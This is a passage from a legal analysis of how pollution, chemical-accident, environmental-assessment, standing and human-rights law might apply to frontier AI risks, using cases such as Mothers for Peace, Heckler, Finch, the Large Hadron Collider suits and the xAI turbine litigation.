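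In *Hinds Investments v Angioli* (2011), the plaintiffs sued makers of dry-cleaning machines, alleging that the machines' manuals told users to pour contaminated water down the drain. A federal appeals court held that this was not enough, because a contributor must have some control over the waste or take an active part in its disposal. A model's answer is quite like an instruction manual, so this decision would be a serious obstacle.

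The Toxic Substances Control Act governs chemicals, but it also covers some organisms. EPA treats a microorganism that combines genetic material from different genera as a new chemical substance, and a business generally has to notify EPA before making one commercially. But that duty applies to whoever makes the organism, not to a company whose software provided advice about it.

The British definition of pollution is broader in one respect. The Environmental Permitting (England and Wales) Regulations 2016 define it, for most purposes, as any emission from human activity that may harm human health or the environment or have certain other effects. The word "may" means that the harm need not be certain. For larger installations, an emission can also be heat, noise or vibration, so pollution does not have to be a substance.

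The definition of pollution does not cover information, because an emission must go from an installation into air, water or land, and ministers named the forms of energy they wanted to include. An operator also needs a permit only for activities that the regulations cover, such as burning fuel or making chemicals, and these do not include training or releasing a model. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, which defines pollution similarly, excludes genetically modified microorganisms from its definition of "substance". Separate containment rules apply to those organisms and place the duties on the laboratory that handles them.

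### Duties to prevent a chemical disaster

Congress did once extend a general duty of safety to the public. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1990 Congress added section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act. Anyone who runs a site that produces, processes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimise the consequences of any release that does occur. Congress tied this duty to OSHA's general duty clause, but its purpose is to prevent releases into the outdoor air, where the victims may be neighbours and not employees. The duty has no minimum quantity and is not confined to a list of chemicals. (A separate programme requires detailed risk plans from sites that hold more than a set amount of a listed substance, such as 2,500 pounds of chlorine.)

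This is close to the duty a regulator of frontier AI would want. A developer would have to look for dangers, build safely and prepare for failure before anybody was hurt. But an *accidental release* means an unanticipated emission of a hazardous substance into the outdoor air from a fixed site, and publishing a model emits no such substance. A laboratory that tested a model's instructions on a live pathogen would come closer to meeting this definition. Even so, when a Senate committee explained what makes a substance extremely hazardous, it mentioned toxicity, reactivity, flammability, volatility and corrosivity, but not infection.

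The general duty in section 112(r) may also not cover deliberate misuse. After the September 2001 attacks, EPA considered using it to make chemical plants protect themselves against terrorists, but held back because the interpretation might not survive in court. EPA would be far less confident that the duty covers a stranger misusing an AI model from hundreds of miles away than an attack on a chlorine tank. Private citizens cannot test the question in court, because Congress barred them from suing under the general duty.

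Britain regulates major chemical sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH), which implemented an EU directive named after Seveso, an Italian town near the site of a 1976 chemical accident. Every operator must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences for people and the environment. This duty covers even very improbable major accidents, so the 1 in 10,000 chance in the release example would not by itself put the risk outside it.

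The regulations, however, apply only if a site holds enough of a listed dangerous substance. The threshold is 10 tonnes for chlorine and 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal. A quantity threshold makes sense for chemicals, because 10 tonnes of chlorine can generally do more damage than one. It makes little sense for pathogens or model weights. A test tube of a pathogen can start an epidemic because the pathogen reproduces, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them almost for free.

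A very large data centre could come under COMAH because of the diesel it keeps for its backup generators, rather than the AI it runs. The threshold for diesel is 2,500 tonnes.

### Data centres and the turbines at Southaven

Pollution law applies to AI's physical infrastructure as it does to any other. In England, an operator needs an environmental permit to burn fuel in plant with a combined thermal input of 50 megawatts or more, and the backup generators at a large data centre can exceed this threshold.

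A current American case concerns the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis run by xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, claiming that xAI had built and was running a power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in its complaint and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 180 tons of fine particles a year. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports a higher claim of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and says the number of turbines has grown. These are the NAACP's figures, and no court has confirmed them.

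xAI argued that the turbines needed no permit because they were mobile. Mississippi's environmental regulator had written in July 2025 that it understood each turbine would stay on a flatbed trailer. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown held that they were not mobile sources under the state's air quality plan and allowed the case to continue. Earlier that month she had refused to let the Justice Department end the lawsuit, which the department had presented as a matter of national security. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. When The Vanguard USA reported the October ruling, she had also not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction.

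The harm here is partly diffuse. The NAACP links the turbines' emissions to asthma, heart disease and premature death among the people nearby, and it can prove that the plant lacked a permit without showing which of them will fall ill. If it wins, xAI may have to pay penalties, obtain permits or shut turbines down, and a shortage of power could delay its next model. But the court would have no reason to consider what that model could do, because the same rules apply whatever the turbines power.

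## Environmental assessment of unlikely disasters

Environmental assessment laws cover more kinds of effect than pollution laws but require much less. A public authority has to study a project's likely effects and publish the results, and can then usually go ahead anyway. The US Supreme Court said in 1989 that the American statute prohibits uninformed decisions but does not prohibit unwise ones.

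That statute is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). An agency often begins with a short *environmental assessment*. If it concludes that the project will have no significant effect, it publishes that finding and can stop there. Otherwise it must write a full *environmental impact statement*, which describes the alternatives and the project's effects, including unavoidable ones. Opponents can ask a court to check that the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences.

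The agency has to study the danger but does not have to remove it, so courts have less reason to require the danger to be probable. Most American law on unlikely disasters comes from lawsuits about nuclear power.

### Fear of an accident, and the accident itself

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983) arose from the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which badly damaged one of the plant's two reactors while the other was shut down for refuelling. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered letting the undamaged reactor restart, a residents' group called PANE argued that the NRC first had to study the psychological harm a restart would cause. Residents had reported anxiety, rashes and aggravated ulcers.

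All nine justices rejected the argument. They accepted that NEPA can cover psychological health, but held that an effect must have a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. The NRC had already studied the physical effects of a restart, which would release low-level radiation, warm the river and increase fog. The residents' distress came instead from the risk of another accident, which the Court did not count as a change in the physical environment because a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world".

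A footnote limits that phrase, which taken alone would exclude every unrealised risk from NEPA. In it, the Court called the effects of an actual accident "an entirely different case" and noted that the NRC had considered several possible accidents. So an agency may have to study a possible disaster, but it need not study the fear that the risk causes. Fear of AI is therefore no basis for relying on NEPA, but the thousand possible deaths in the release example are not excluded.

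In the chatbot example, the hundred deaths from bad advice probably would not count as environmental effects, because no change in the physical environment would have caused them. The Court applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical in which federal rules were so strict that many hospitals closed and patients died for lack of care. Those deaths would not be environmental effects, however many there were. An outbreak is different, because a pathogen that spreads through air or water changes the physical environment.

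### From the worst case to credible evidence

The Council on Environmental Quality, which Congress created in NEPA to advise the president, once had a rule for disasters of unknown probability. If an agency could not obtain important information, it had to write a "worst-case analysis" and indicate how likely the worst case was. In 1981 the Council gave the example of a power station whose cooling system might suck in young fish. If nobody knew how many, the agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery.

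The Council replaced this rule in 1986. Agencies then had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects using generally accepted scientific methods. They still had to consider low-probability catastrophes if the analysis rested on credible evidence and not on "pure conjecture". A campaigner could have used a very thin theory to demand an analysis of human extinction under the older rule. Test results showing that a model helps novices make a pathogen would probably have been enough to require an analysis under the newer rule, but a claim that a future model might escape human control would have been open to dispute.

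Neither rule is in force. The Council removed all its NEPA regulations in April 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, and confirmed the removal in January 2026. Agencies now rely on their own procedures and on the statute, which Congress amended in 2023 to refer to "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

Decisions about nuclear power still offer some guidance on probability. In *New York v NRC* (2012), a case about spent fuel, the D.C. Circuit held that an agency must consider both the probability of a harmful event and its consequences. It can ignore the consequences only if the event is so improbable as to be "remote and speculative". In 2001 an NRC licensing board had applied that label to a spent-fuel accident with a probability of about 1 in 5 million a year or less. The outbreak in the release example is 500 times more likely than that. If a federal agency had to approve the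 release, it would struggle to dismiss the outbreak as too improbable to study, though it might try to dismiss it on the ground that a criminal would have to cause it.

### Terrorist attacks on nuclear sites

Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether an agency must study crimes that outsiders might commit. *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), decided by the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, concerned a plan to store spent fuel in up to 140 casks at the Diablo Canyon power station in California. The NRC refused to study a terrorist attack on the casks. It argued that an attack was too far removed from its licensing decision, that nobody could determine the risk, that NEPA no longer required worst-case analysis, and that security secrets did not belong in a public process.

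The court found all four reasons unreasonable. It distinguished three events: the government's decision, a change in the physical environment, and the effect on people. PANE had failed because the physical change and the effect on people were too loosely connected. With terrorism, the doubtful connection was between the government's decision and the physical change, and there the court asked only whether an attack was "remote and highly speculative". The court had earlier described nuclear war that way, when campaigners opposed an Air Force communications network. It would not describe an attack on Diablo Canyon that way, partly because the NRC was carrying out a "top to bottom" review of security against such attacks.

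The court also held that the NRC did not need a numerical probability. It could study how terrorists might attack, where the site was vulnerable and what might escape. The need for secrecy might justify changing the procedure, for example by withholding parts of the study from the public, but it did not excuse the agency from doing the study. If a federal agency ever had to assess a frontier model, this ruling would answer any objection from the developer that nobody can put a number on misuse or that publishing the details would help criminals.

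Three years later the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, reached the opposite conclusion in *New Jersey v NRC* (2009). New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant before renewing its licence for 20 years. The court found no reasonably close causal relationship between the renewal and an attack. It also relied on the NRC's earlier finding that an attack would do no more damage than the severe accidents the agency had already studied. New Jersey had offered no evidence to contradict that finding.

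On 10 April, ten days after the ruling, Bauser (2009) told the judges considering a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain about it in *Recent Court of Appeals Decision in New Jersey Dep't. of Environmental Protection*. Bauser was acting for a nuclear industry body that objected to the terrorism analysis there. Two days later, Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) pointed out that the appeals courts were now split.

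The Supreme Court has not resolved the split. Lighty (2014), in *Circuit-Splitting the Atom*, writes that four of the five appeals courts to consider the question exclude crimes by third parties, though he worked for the NRC at the time. He supports the majority view with two civil cases that held fertiliser manufacturers not responsible for the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, because the bombers' crimes broke the chain of causation. An AI developer would cite those cases.

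Whether a disaster would involve a third party's crime seems less relevant to NEPA than to a claim for damages. A manufacturer that loses a civil case has to pay for somebody else's crime, whereas an agency that studies a possible crime only has to write about it. In *Metropolitan Edison*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that a causal link too weak for one purpose might be strong enough for the other. The Ninth Circuit is in the minority, but it probably has the better argument about NEPA's purpose.

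The practical difference has been modest. Later in 2006, the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to a Department of Energy laboratory for dangerous pathogens. According to Lighty, the department then began to consider deliberate attacks in its assessments nationwide, while the NRC did so only in the Ninth Circuit's territory. For Diablo Canyon, the NRC wrote a supplementary assessment but again declined to prepare a full impact statement. The Ninth Circuit rejected the campaigners' second challenge in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011).

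### Engineered bacteria on a potato field

The closest precedent for a new technology is the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Two scientists at Berkeley wanted to spray potatoes, tomatoes and beans with bacteria they had engineered not to trigger frost. No experiment approved by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had released genetically engineered organisms into the open environment before. A congressional report described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk".

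The scientists needed NIH's approval because their university received NIH money for genetic research. NIH's advisory committee first supported the plan by 7 votes to 5, with two abstentions. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour, and the director approved the experiment.

NIH had warned in its 1976 impact statement that engineered organisms might spread and multiply, and that ending the experiments would not then stop the spread. But the records of the committee's decision contained only one sentence about this danger, saying that few cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. The evaluator had taken it almost word for word from the scientists' application. The court held that this was far from enough and blocked the experiment until NIH had assessed it properly. It added that an agency could not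 simply say that the effects were unknown.

Several features of the case recur in frontier AI. The technology was new, so there was no record of accidents, and most specialists were unworried. The organisms could reproduce, so a mistake might be irreversible, as it would be if a developer published a dangerous model's weights and strangers copied them. The court did not require proof of danger before ordering a serious study. It also objected that the regulator had repeated the applicant's reassurance, which an agency can easily be tempted to do when the developer knows far more than it does.

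However, the court refused to block NIH's approval of all other releases, and it required NIH only to consider writing an impact statement about the whole programme. In 1986 another court upheld a federal permit for testing engineered bacteria under the pesticide statute, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The Berkeley scientists planted their treated potatoes in 1987.

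Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result in *Heckler* but thought it would be a "national catastrophe" if lawsuits crippled genetic engineering. He noted that the campaigners had ignored NIH's invitation to comment and then gone to court. His complaint is a fair one about assessment laws in general, because opponents of a project can use a paperwork defect to delay it even if the missing study would have found nothing.

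### A railway and its oil

The Supreme Court shared some of MacKinnon's impatience in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board for not studying the effects of extra drilling at one end and extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none because, as ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) summarises, the drilling and refining were projects separate from the railway in time and place.

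The Court also told judges to defer to agencies over what to study and in how much detail. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide "Substantial Deference" to Agencies* (2025) explains that this deference generally covers an agency's decision to leave out the effects of conduct it has no authority to regulate. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a court that finds a defect in the study does not always have to suspend the approval while the agency fixes the defect.

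A court today might still decide *Heckler* the same way, because NIH had the power to refuse the experiment, and the spread of the bacteria would have been an effect of that experiment, not of some other project. But the court would probably accept a much less detailed study. *Mothers for Peace* seems more likely to be decided differently, because a terrorist attack is a separate act by somebody the NRC does not regulate, even though the NRC does regulate the site's defences.

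### Finch and the British and European rules

Britain and the EU have a similar procedure. Under the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, and the British regulations that implemented it, a developer must prepare an environmental statement for certain types of project that are likely to have significant effects. The authority must take the statement into account before giving consent. English judges accept that an effect can be "likely" without being more likely than not. In *Bateman* (2011), the Court of Appeal thought that any serious possibility would suffice.

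Since 2017 the assessment has also had to include the significant effects expected from a project's vulnerability to relevant major accidents or disasters. For a chemical works beside a river, the assessor would consider what a flood might wash out of the tanks. A 2020 primer from IEMA, the professional body for environmental assessors, gives terrorism as an example of a disaster, so British practice may be closer to the Ninth Circuit's approach than to the Third's. But the accident or disaster must be relevant to the particular project, and the rule does not require a survey of everything that might go wrong.

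*Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024) raised nearly the same question as *Seven County*, and the UK Supreme Court gave the opposite answer. Surrey had given a company permission to extract oil at Horse Hill over about 20 years. The company's environmental statement covered greenhouse gases from the site itself, about 140,000 tonnes, but left out those from burning the oil, which would exceed 10 million tonnes. The court held, by three votes to two, that the permission was unlawful because burning the oil was an effect of extracting it, even though other companies would refine the oil and motorists would burn it somewhere else.

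Lord Leggatt, for the majority, relied on the facts that somebody would inevitably burn the oil and that anyone could estimate the emissions with a simple calculation. He contrasted oil with steel, which manufacturers can make into many different products. The effects of using those products would not necessarily count as effects of the steelworks, because nobody could predict those effects.

### Is misuse an effect of the data centre?

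Pollution law applies to a data centre's turbines and generators. An opponent of frontier AI might want the data centre's environmental assessment to cover the AI models as well.

If a company seeks consent for a data centre and tells its investors that it will be used to train its next frontier model, the best argument for including misuse in the environmental assessment is that the model is the data centre's product, just as the oil was the product of the wells in *Finch*. American courts have also looked beyond a building to the activity inside it. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985) concerned an Army facility in Utah for testing aerosols. The court did not require an impact statement on the possible testing of genetically altered material there, but it found the Army's assessment of the facility inadequate. If the company's own safety documents describe how criminals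 might misuse its models to make a pathogen, it can hardly argue that the danger is unforeseeable.

A data centre, however, resembles a steelworks more than an oil well. The same chips can train a frontier model, forecast the weather or process a company's payroll, and the operator can switch between these uses without altering the building. When the authority decides whether to grant consent, the model usually does not exist yet, so it cannot be tested. The developer may also train it across several sites and release it from no particular site. If refused consent for one site, the developer can train the same model elsewhere, so the authority could not say how much of the danger to attribute to the project.

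In the United States the second argument would almost certainly win. An agency that approves a power line or the filling of a wetland has no authority over what a model can do, and after *Seven County* it could treat misuse as someone else's conduct, separate in time and place. The opponent would have a better case if the agency controlled the model's training. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. If it commissioned a model there for biological research, it would be in much the same position as NIH in *Heckler*.

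In Britain, *Finch* leaves slightly more room to argue that these harms must be assessed, and the argument is stronger for the chatbot than for the release. The oil in *Finch* was certain to be burned, whereas the release has only a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak. The chatbot's hundred deaths a year, however, are practically certain and easy to calculate from the stated numbers. The British regulations also list human health among the things to assess, without the strict American requirement of a link to the physical environment. If a company built a data centre solely to run that chatbot, an objector could plausibly argue that the deaths were effects of the project. The company would reply that the law concerns what a development does to its surroundings, not the quality of the advice its computers give, and a planning authority would probably agree.

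The duty to consider major accidents and disasters would not help an opponent much either. The opponent could argue that thieves might steal the model's weights from the site, but the theft would have to lead to significant effects on people or the environment, which would again depend on what a criminal did with the weights afterwards.

### Training a model needs no permit

A more basic limitation is that assessment laws apply only when a public authority has a decision to make. Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* quotes *Seven County*, in which the Supreme Court described the projects NEPA covers as those "built, funded, or approved by the Federal Government". A private company normally needs no federal permission to train or release a model, so there is no decision to assess, even if the danger is obvious.

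A project can have some federal involvement and still fall outside NEPA. In the 2023 amendments, Congress excluded private projects that have little or no federal funding, or where federal involvement is minimal and the agency cannot control the outcome. Before that, a judge in Hawaii had dismissed a NEPA claim about the Large Hadron Collider because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to presume that federal aid covering less than half the cost of a large data centre does not bring the project under NEPA.

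Environmental review of research funding is similarly limited. In ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Department of Agriculture did not have to write an impact statement about its research on larger and faster-growing animals, because choosing a focus for research is not a proposal for action. A government that decided to fund more work on frontier AI could probably make the same argument.

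Voluntary testing does not fill the gap either. In the 1980s, private companies could submit their experiments to NIH but did not have to, and the trial judge in *Heckler* refused to block NIH's approval of these experiments because he doubted he had jurisdiction. A developer that lets the UK's AI Security Institute test its model is in a similar position, since it doesn't need anyone's consent to release the model afterwards. The D.C. Circuit did observe that NIH's guidelines mattered beyond the experiments they bound, because private companies followed them voluntarily and judges might use them as a standard in claims for damages.

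The trigger for assessment is even narrower in British and European law, because a "project" means construction or some other intervention in natural surroundings. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that renewing Brussels Airport's operating permit was not a project, since the renewal involved no works that changed the site. By that reasoning, a company that uses an existing data centre to train a much more dangerous model has not begun a new project.

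If Congress required a federal licence to release a frontier model, issuing the licence could trigger NEPA unless Congress exempted it. The agency might then have to study a possible outbreak before approving a model, and *Heckler* would become directly relevant. A British licence would not have the same effect, because releasing a model involves no construction, so Parliament would have to include a duty to assess that risk in the new law.

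## Who can go to court before the harm occurs

A breach of duty has no legal consequence unless somebody can bring it before a court. A private person needs standing to do that, and lawsuits about risk often fail for lack of it before a judge considers how dangerous the project is.

### Injury, cause and remedy

American federal courts decide only genuine disputes between parties with something at stake. The Supreme Court's usual test, from *Lujan v Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), requires an *injury in fact*, a concrete harm to the claimant that has already happened or is imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, and a ruling in the claimant's favour must be likely to remedy or prevent it.

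Every part of this test is hard to meet in the release example. Nobody has fallen ill, and nobody would until a criminal misused the model. If nineteen other companies had released similar models, an order against one developer would remove only a twentieth of the danger.

The Court took a strict view of imminence in *Clapper v Amnesty International* (2013). A law let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, and lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged it because they regularly spoke to likely targets. They lost by five votes to four. The majority held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the interception they feared depended on a chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do. Some claimants had travelled abroad to speak to their contacts in person, but the majority said that people cannot create standing by spending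 money to avoid a speculative harm.

The Court does not always require harm to be "certainly impending," a standard that would exclude almost every claim about a small risk if read literally. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and a year later it treated the two phrases as alternatives. It has not said how large a substantial risk must be.

The remedy matters too. In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let only those people claim damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 had merely faced a risk that the agency would send theirs. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a dangerously swerving motorist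 and arrives safely, which is normally a reason to celebrate, not to sue. It added that a person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can ask for an injunction, a court order to prevent the harm. So past endangerment by an AI developer would not by itself support a claim for damages in a federal court, but a claimant might be able to stop a release that was still dangerous. (State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are more generous.)

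*Massachusetts v EPA* is the most helpful precedent for a harm that everybody shares. The Supreme Court accepted that climate change affects the whole world, but held that Massachusetts still had an injury of its own because the rising sea was already taking the state's coastal land. The Court thought regulating new vehicles was enough of a remedy, even though it would only slow the warming. It also called the risk of catastrophic harm "remote" but "nevertheless real".

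A state could similarly argue that an outbreak would kill its residents and fill its public hospitals, and that removing one of twenty dangerous models would be worthwhile. But Massachusetts had already lost some coast, and the release has harmed nobody. The majority in that case also gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state. When Texas and Louisiana lost a 2023 immigration case for lack of standing, three justices suggested that lower courts should stop relying on that idea.

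### Skin cancer among half a million members

The D.C. Circuit put numbers on the injury in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). EPA had allowed new production and imports of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, for uses that lacked a good substitute. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because of the risk to its members. Its expert expected the 16.8 million pounds of new methyl bromide to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

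The judges first dismissed the case, in March 2006, because they thought the yearly risk to NRDC's members was trivial. They calculated that even if the members were immortal, the first death among them would take about 12,000 years. In August they changed their minds. EPA's own expert had told them that yearly figures were not practical and that they should use the risk over a lifetime. The lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer was 1 in 200,000 according to the pesticide industry and 1 in 129,000 according to EPA. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the expected number of cases was:

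500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5, or 500,000 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.9.

The court inferred that two to four members would develop cancer, and held that this was enough for standing. (NRDC then lost anyway, because the international decisions it relied on were not enforceable law.)

Both opinions concerned the same pollution, but the first measured its risk in deaths per year and the second in nonfatal cancers per lifetime. Similarly, the water in the *Benzene* case looked harmless when its risk was measured per glass. The D.C. Circuit expressed no opinion on whether judges should use numbers at all to decide who can sue before harm occurs.

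Appeals courts have disagreed about whether a small risk of harm is enough to bring a case. In *Baur v Veneman* (2003), the Second Circuit let a man challenge rules that allowed people to eat meat from cattle too ill to walk, even though nobody had yet found mad cow disease in the United States. The court said that the probability required depends on the severity of the harm, which is close to the reasoning in *Ethyl*. The Eighth Circuit was stricter in *Shain v Veneman* (2004), where homeowners feared that a sewage plant on a floodplain might harm their property. It considered a flood expected once a century too speculative, although such a flood is a hundred times more likely in any given year than the outbreak in the release example.

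### Why more members help with one example

Suppose an association sues over each example, and that all its members use the chatbot and live where the outbreak could reach them. If it has *n* members, the chance that at least one of them dies from using the chatbot in a given year is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*.

For the release, an outbreak has to happen first. If it does, it kills 1,000 of the 100 million people exposed, or 1 in 100,000. The chance that at least one member dies is therefore:

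1/10,000 × [1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*].

| Members | Chatbot: chance that a member dies in a year | Release: chance that a member dies in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 5,000 | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 205,000 |
| 500,000 | 39% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million | Practically certain | 1 in 10,000 |

Deaths caused by the chatbot are independent of each other, so each new member raises the chance that at least one member of the association will die. In the release example, all the deaths come from the same outbreak, so adding members raises that chance at first, but never above the chance of the outbreak itself. Even if the whole exposed population joined, the association could not show that a death was likely.

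The lifetime measure from the NRDC case gives a similar result. Over 50 years, a chatbot user's risk of death would be 1 in 20,000, ten times the industry's figure for skin cancer. An association with 500,000 members could expect 25 deaths. Each person's risk from the release over the same period would be 1 in 20 million, a hundredth of the skin cancer figure, and the chance of any outbreak would still be only 1 in 200.

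The chatbot association probably could no longer rely on this arithmetic, however. In *Summers v Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an association must name at least one member who has suffered or will suffer harm. The majority rejected the dissenters' argument that the Sierra Club, with more than 700,000 members, must have some who would visit the forests affected by the rules it was challenging. The chatbot association could easily name members who use the product, but it could not identify which of them will die.

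Its lawyers could reply that the injury is the exposure, not the death, so any user would qualify. But the number of members would then be irrelevant, and a one-in-a-million risk to one person would have to be enough. The D.C. Circuit had already become stricter in *Public Citizen v NHTSA* (2007), which required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. The best claimant would probably be a user from an especially vulnerable group who faced a risk of about 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier variant of the example.

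### The end of the world in two courtrooms

Courts have come closest to judging a speculative global catastrophe in two lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva in which the European research organisation CERN smashes subatomic particles together at nearly the speed of light.

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008. They alleged that collisions in CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, a "strangelet" that would convert all ordinary matter into more of itself, or a magnetic monopole that would start another runaway reaction. They sued CERN and several American bodies, including the Department of Energy, and argued that the American bodies should have completed an environmental review under NEPA. The government relied on a CERN safety report that found no basis for concern. Sheldon Glashow and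 Frank Wilczek, both Nobel laureates in physics, asked to file a brief as friends of the court.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii held that she had no jurisdiction because CERN's collider was not a "major Federal action", the kind for which NEPA requires an impact statement. The United States had contributed $531 million of about $5.84 billion in construction costs and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. She expressly left aside the government's arguments about standing and about whether a court order could achieve anything, and she did not decide whether the collider was safe. She wrote that the debate over its safety was of concern to more than physicists, but that Congress had not passed NEPA so that such a debate could take place in a federal court.

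On appeal, the Ninth Circuit gave a different reason in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), holding that Wagner had no standing because he failed all three parts of the test. An injury in fact requires a "credible threat of harm", and he had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". The US government did not control the collider, so its failure to write an impact statement could not cause the destruction of the Earth. Since nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, a ruling for Wagner would not have affected the experiments.

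This decision has limited authority because the Ninth Circuit marked it as not precedent, and the points about causation and remedy would have defeated Wagner even if the danger had been real. The judges did not say how probable the end of the world must be before somebody may sue to prevent it, or whether a danger that threatens everyone equally can count as an injury personal to the claimant. A claimant who sued an American AI developer over its own model would at least be suing the party that controls the alleged source of the danger.

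The German case addressed the substance in more depth. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked the courts to make Germany, a member of CERN, press for a limit on the collider's energy. She feared that the planet might have less than five years left. After losing in two administrative courts, she complained to the German Federal Constitutional Court that they had violated her constitutional right to life. The Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear the complaint, but explained what the state's duty to protect life requires when scientists disagree.

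The court said that the greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. A disaster of apocalyptic proportions from a scientific project must be "practically excluded". If scientists discuss such a disaster as a comprehensible possibility, or at least cannot entirely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is taking part in the risky activity, it must stop. Everyone in a technological society has to bear the residual risk that is left after these steps.

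This standard would be very demanding if anyone could invoke it by describing a disaster, so the court required a warning to be coherent before the state has to respond to it. The complainant had to deal with the counter-arguments, but several of her ideas were unpublished and not even worked out in outline. She could not rely on a chain of events that nobody could test independently, or simply distrust the laws of physics or demand that the government disprove her theory. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report on the ruling, the court found that she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen.

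The court added that the size of the feared harm did not excuse these gaps, because otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by predicting a severe enough disaster. It also held that weighing scientific opinions is the government's job, and that judges should only check whether the government has done it responsibly. It did not decide whether Germany has any duty to protect people from a danger created by an international organisation it belongs to.

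A complaint about frontier AI could probably satisfy the requirement of coherence more easily than one about the collider, since other people can repeat a developer's tests for biological misuse. The physicists also had an unusually good answer to the collider's critics, because cosmic rays have always produced similar collisions in the atmosphere without destroying anything, and advanced AI has no comparable natural record. A complainant would still have to show that the state had taken no precautions or wholly inadequate ones, which is difficult when judges defer to the government's reading of the science. The strictest part of the ruling would also not cover the release example, because an outbreak that kills a thousand people is not apocalyptic.

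### The right to life in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and 45 other states, protects life under Article 2 and private life, family and home under Article 8. It places duties on governments, so a claimant would have to argue that the state had failed to control AI developers. Only a *victim* of a violation can apply to the court in Strasbourg, and the Convention does not allow claims on behalf of the general public.

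The usual test for a failure to prevent a killing comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The authorities violate Article 2 if they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone else's crime, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The family lost because the police had never had clear enough evidence of such a risk. The test helps in the release example because a state may have to prevent a third party's crime, but nobody can identify the people an outbreak would kill. The Strasbourg court has sometimes relaxed that requirement, as in *Mastromatteo v Italy* (2002), where prisoners on leave killed a passer-by. The court recognised a duty to protect society in general from dangerous prisoners, but found that Italy had not breached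 it.

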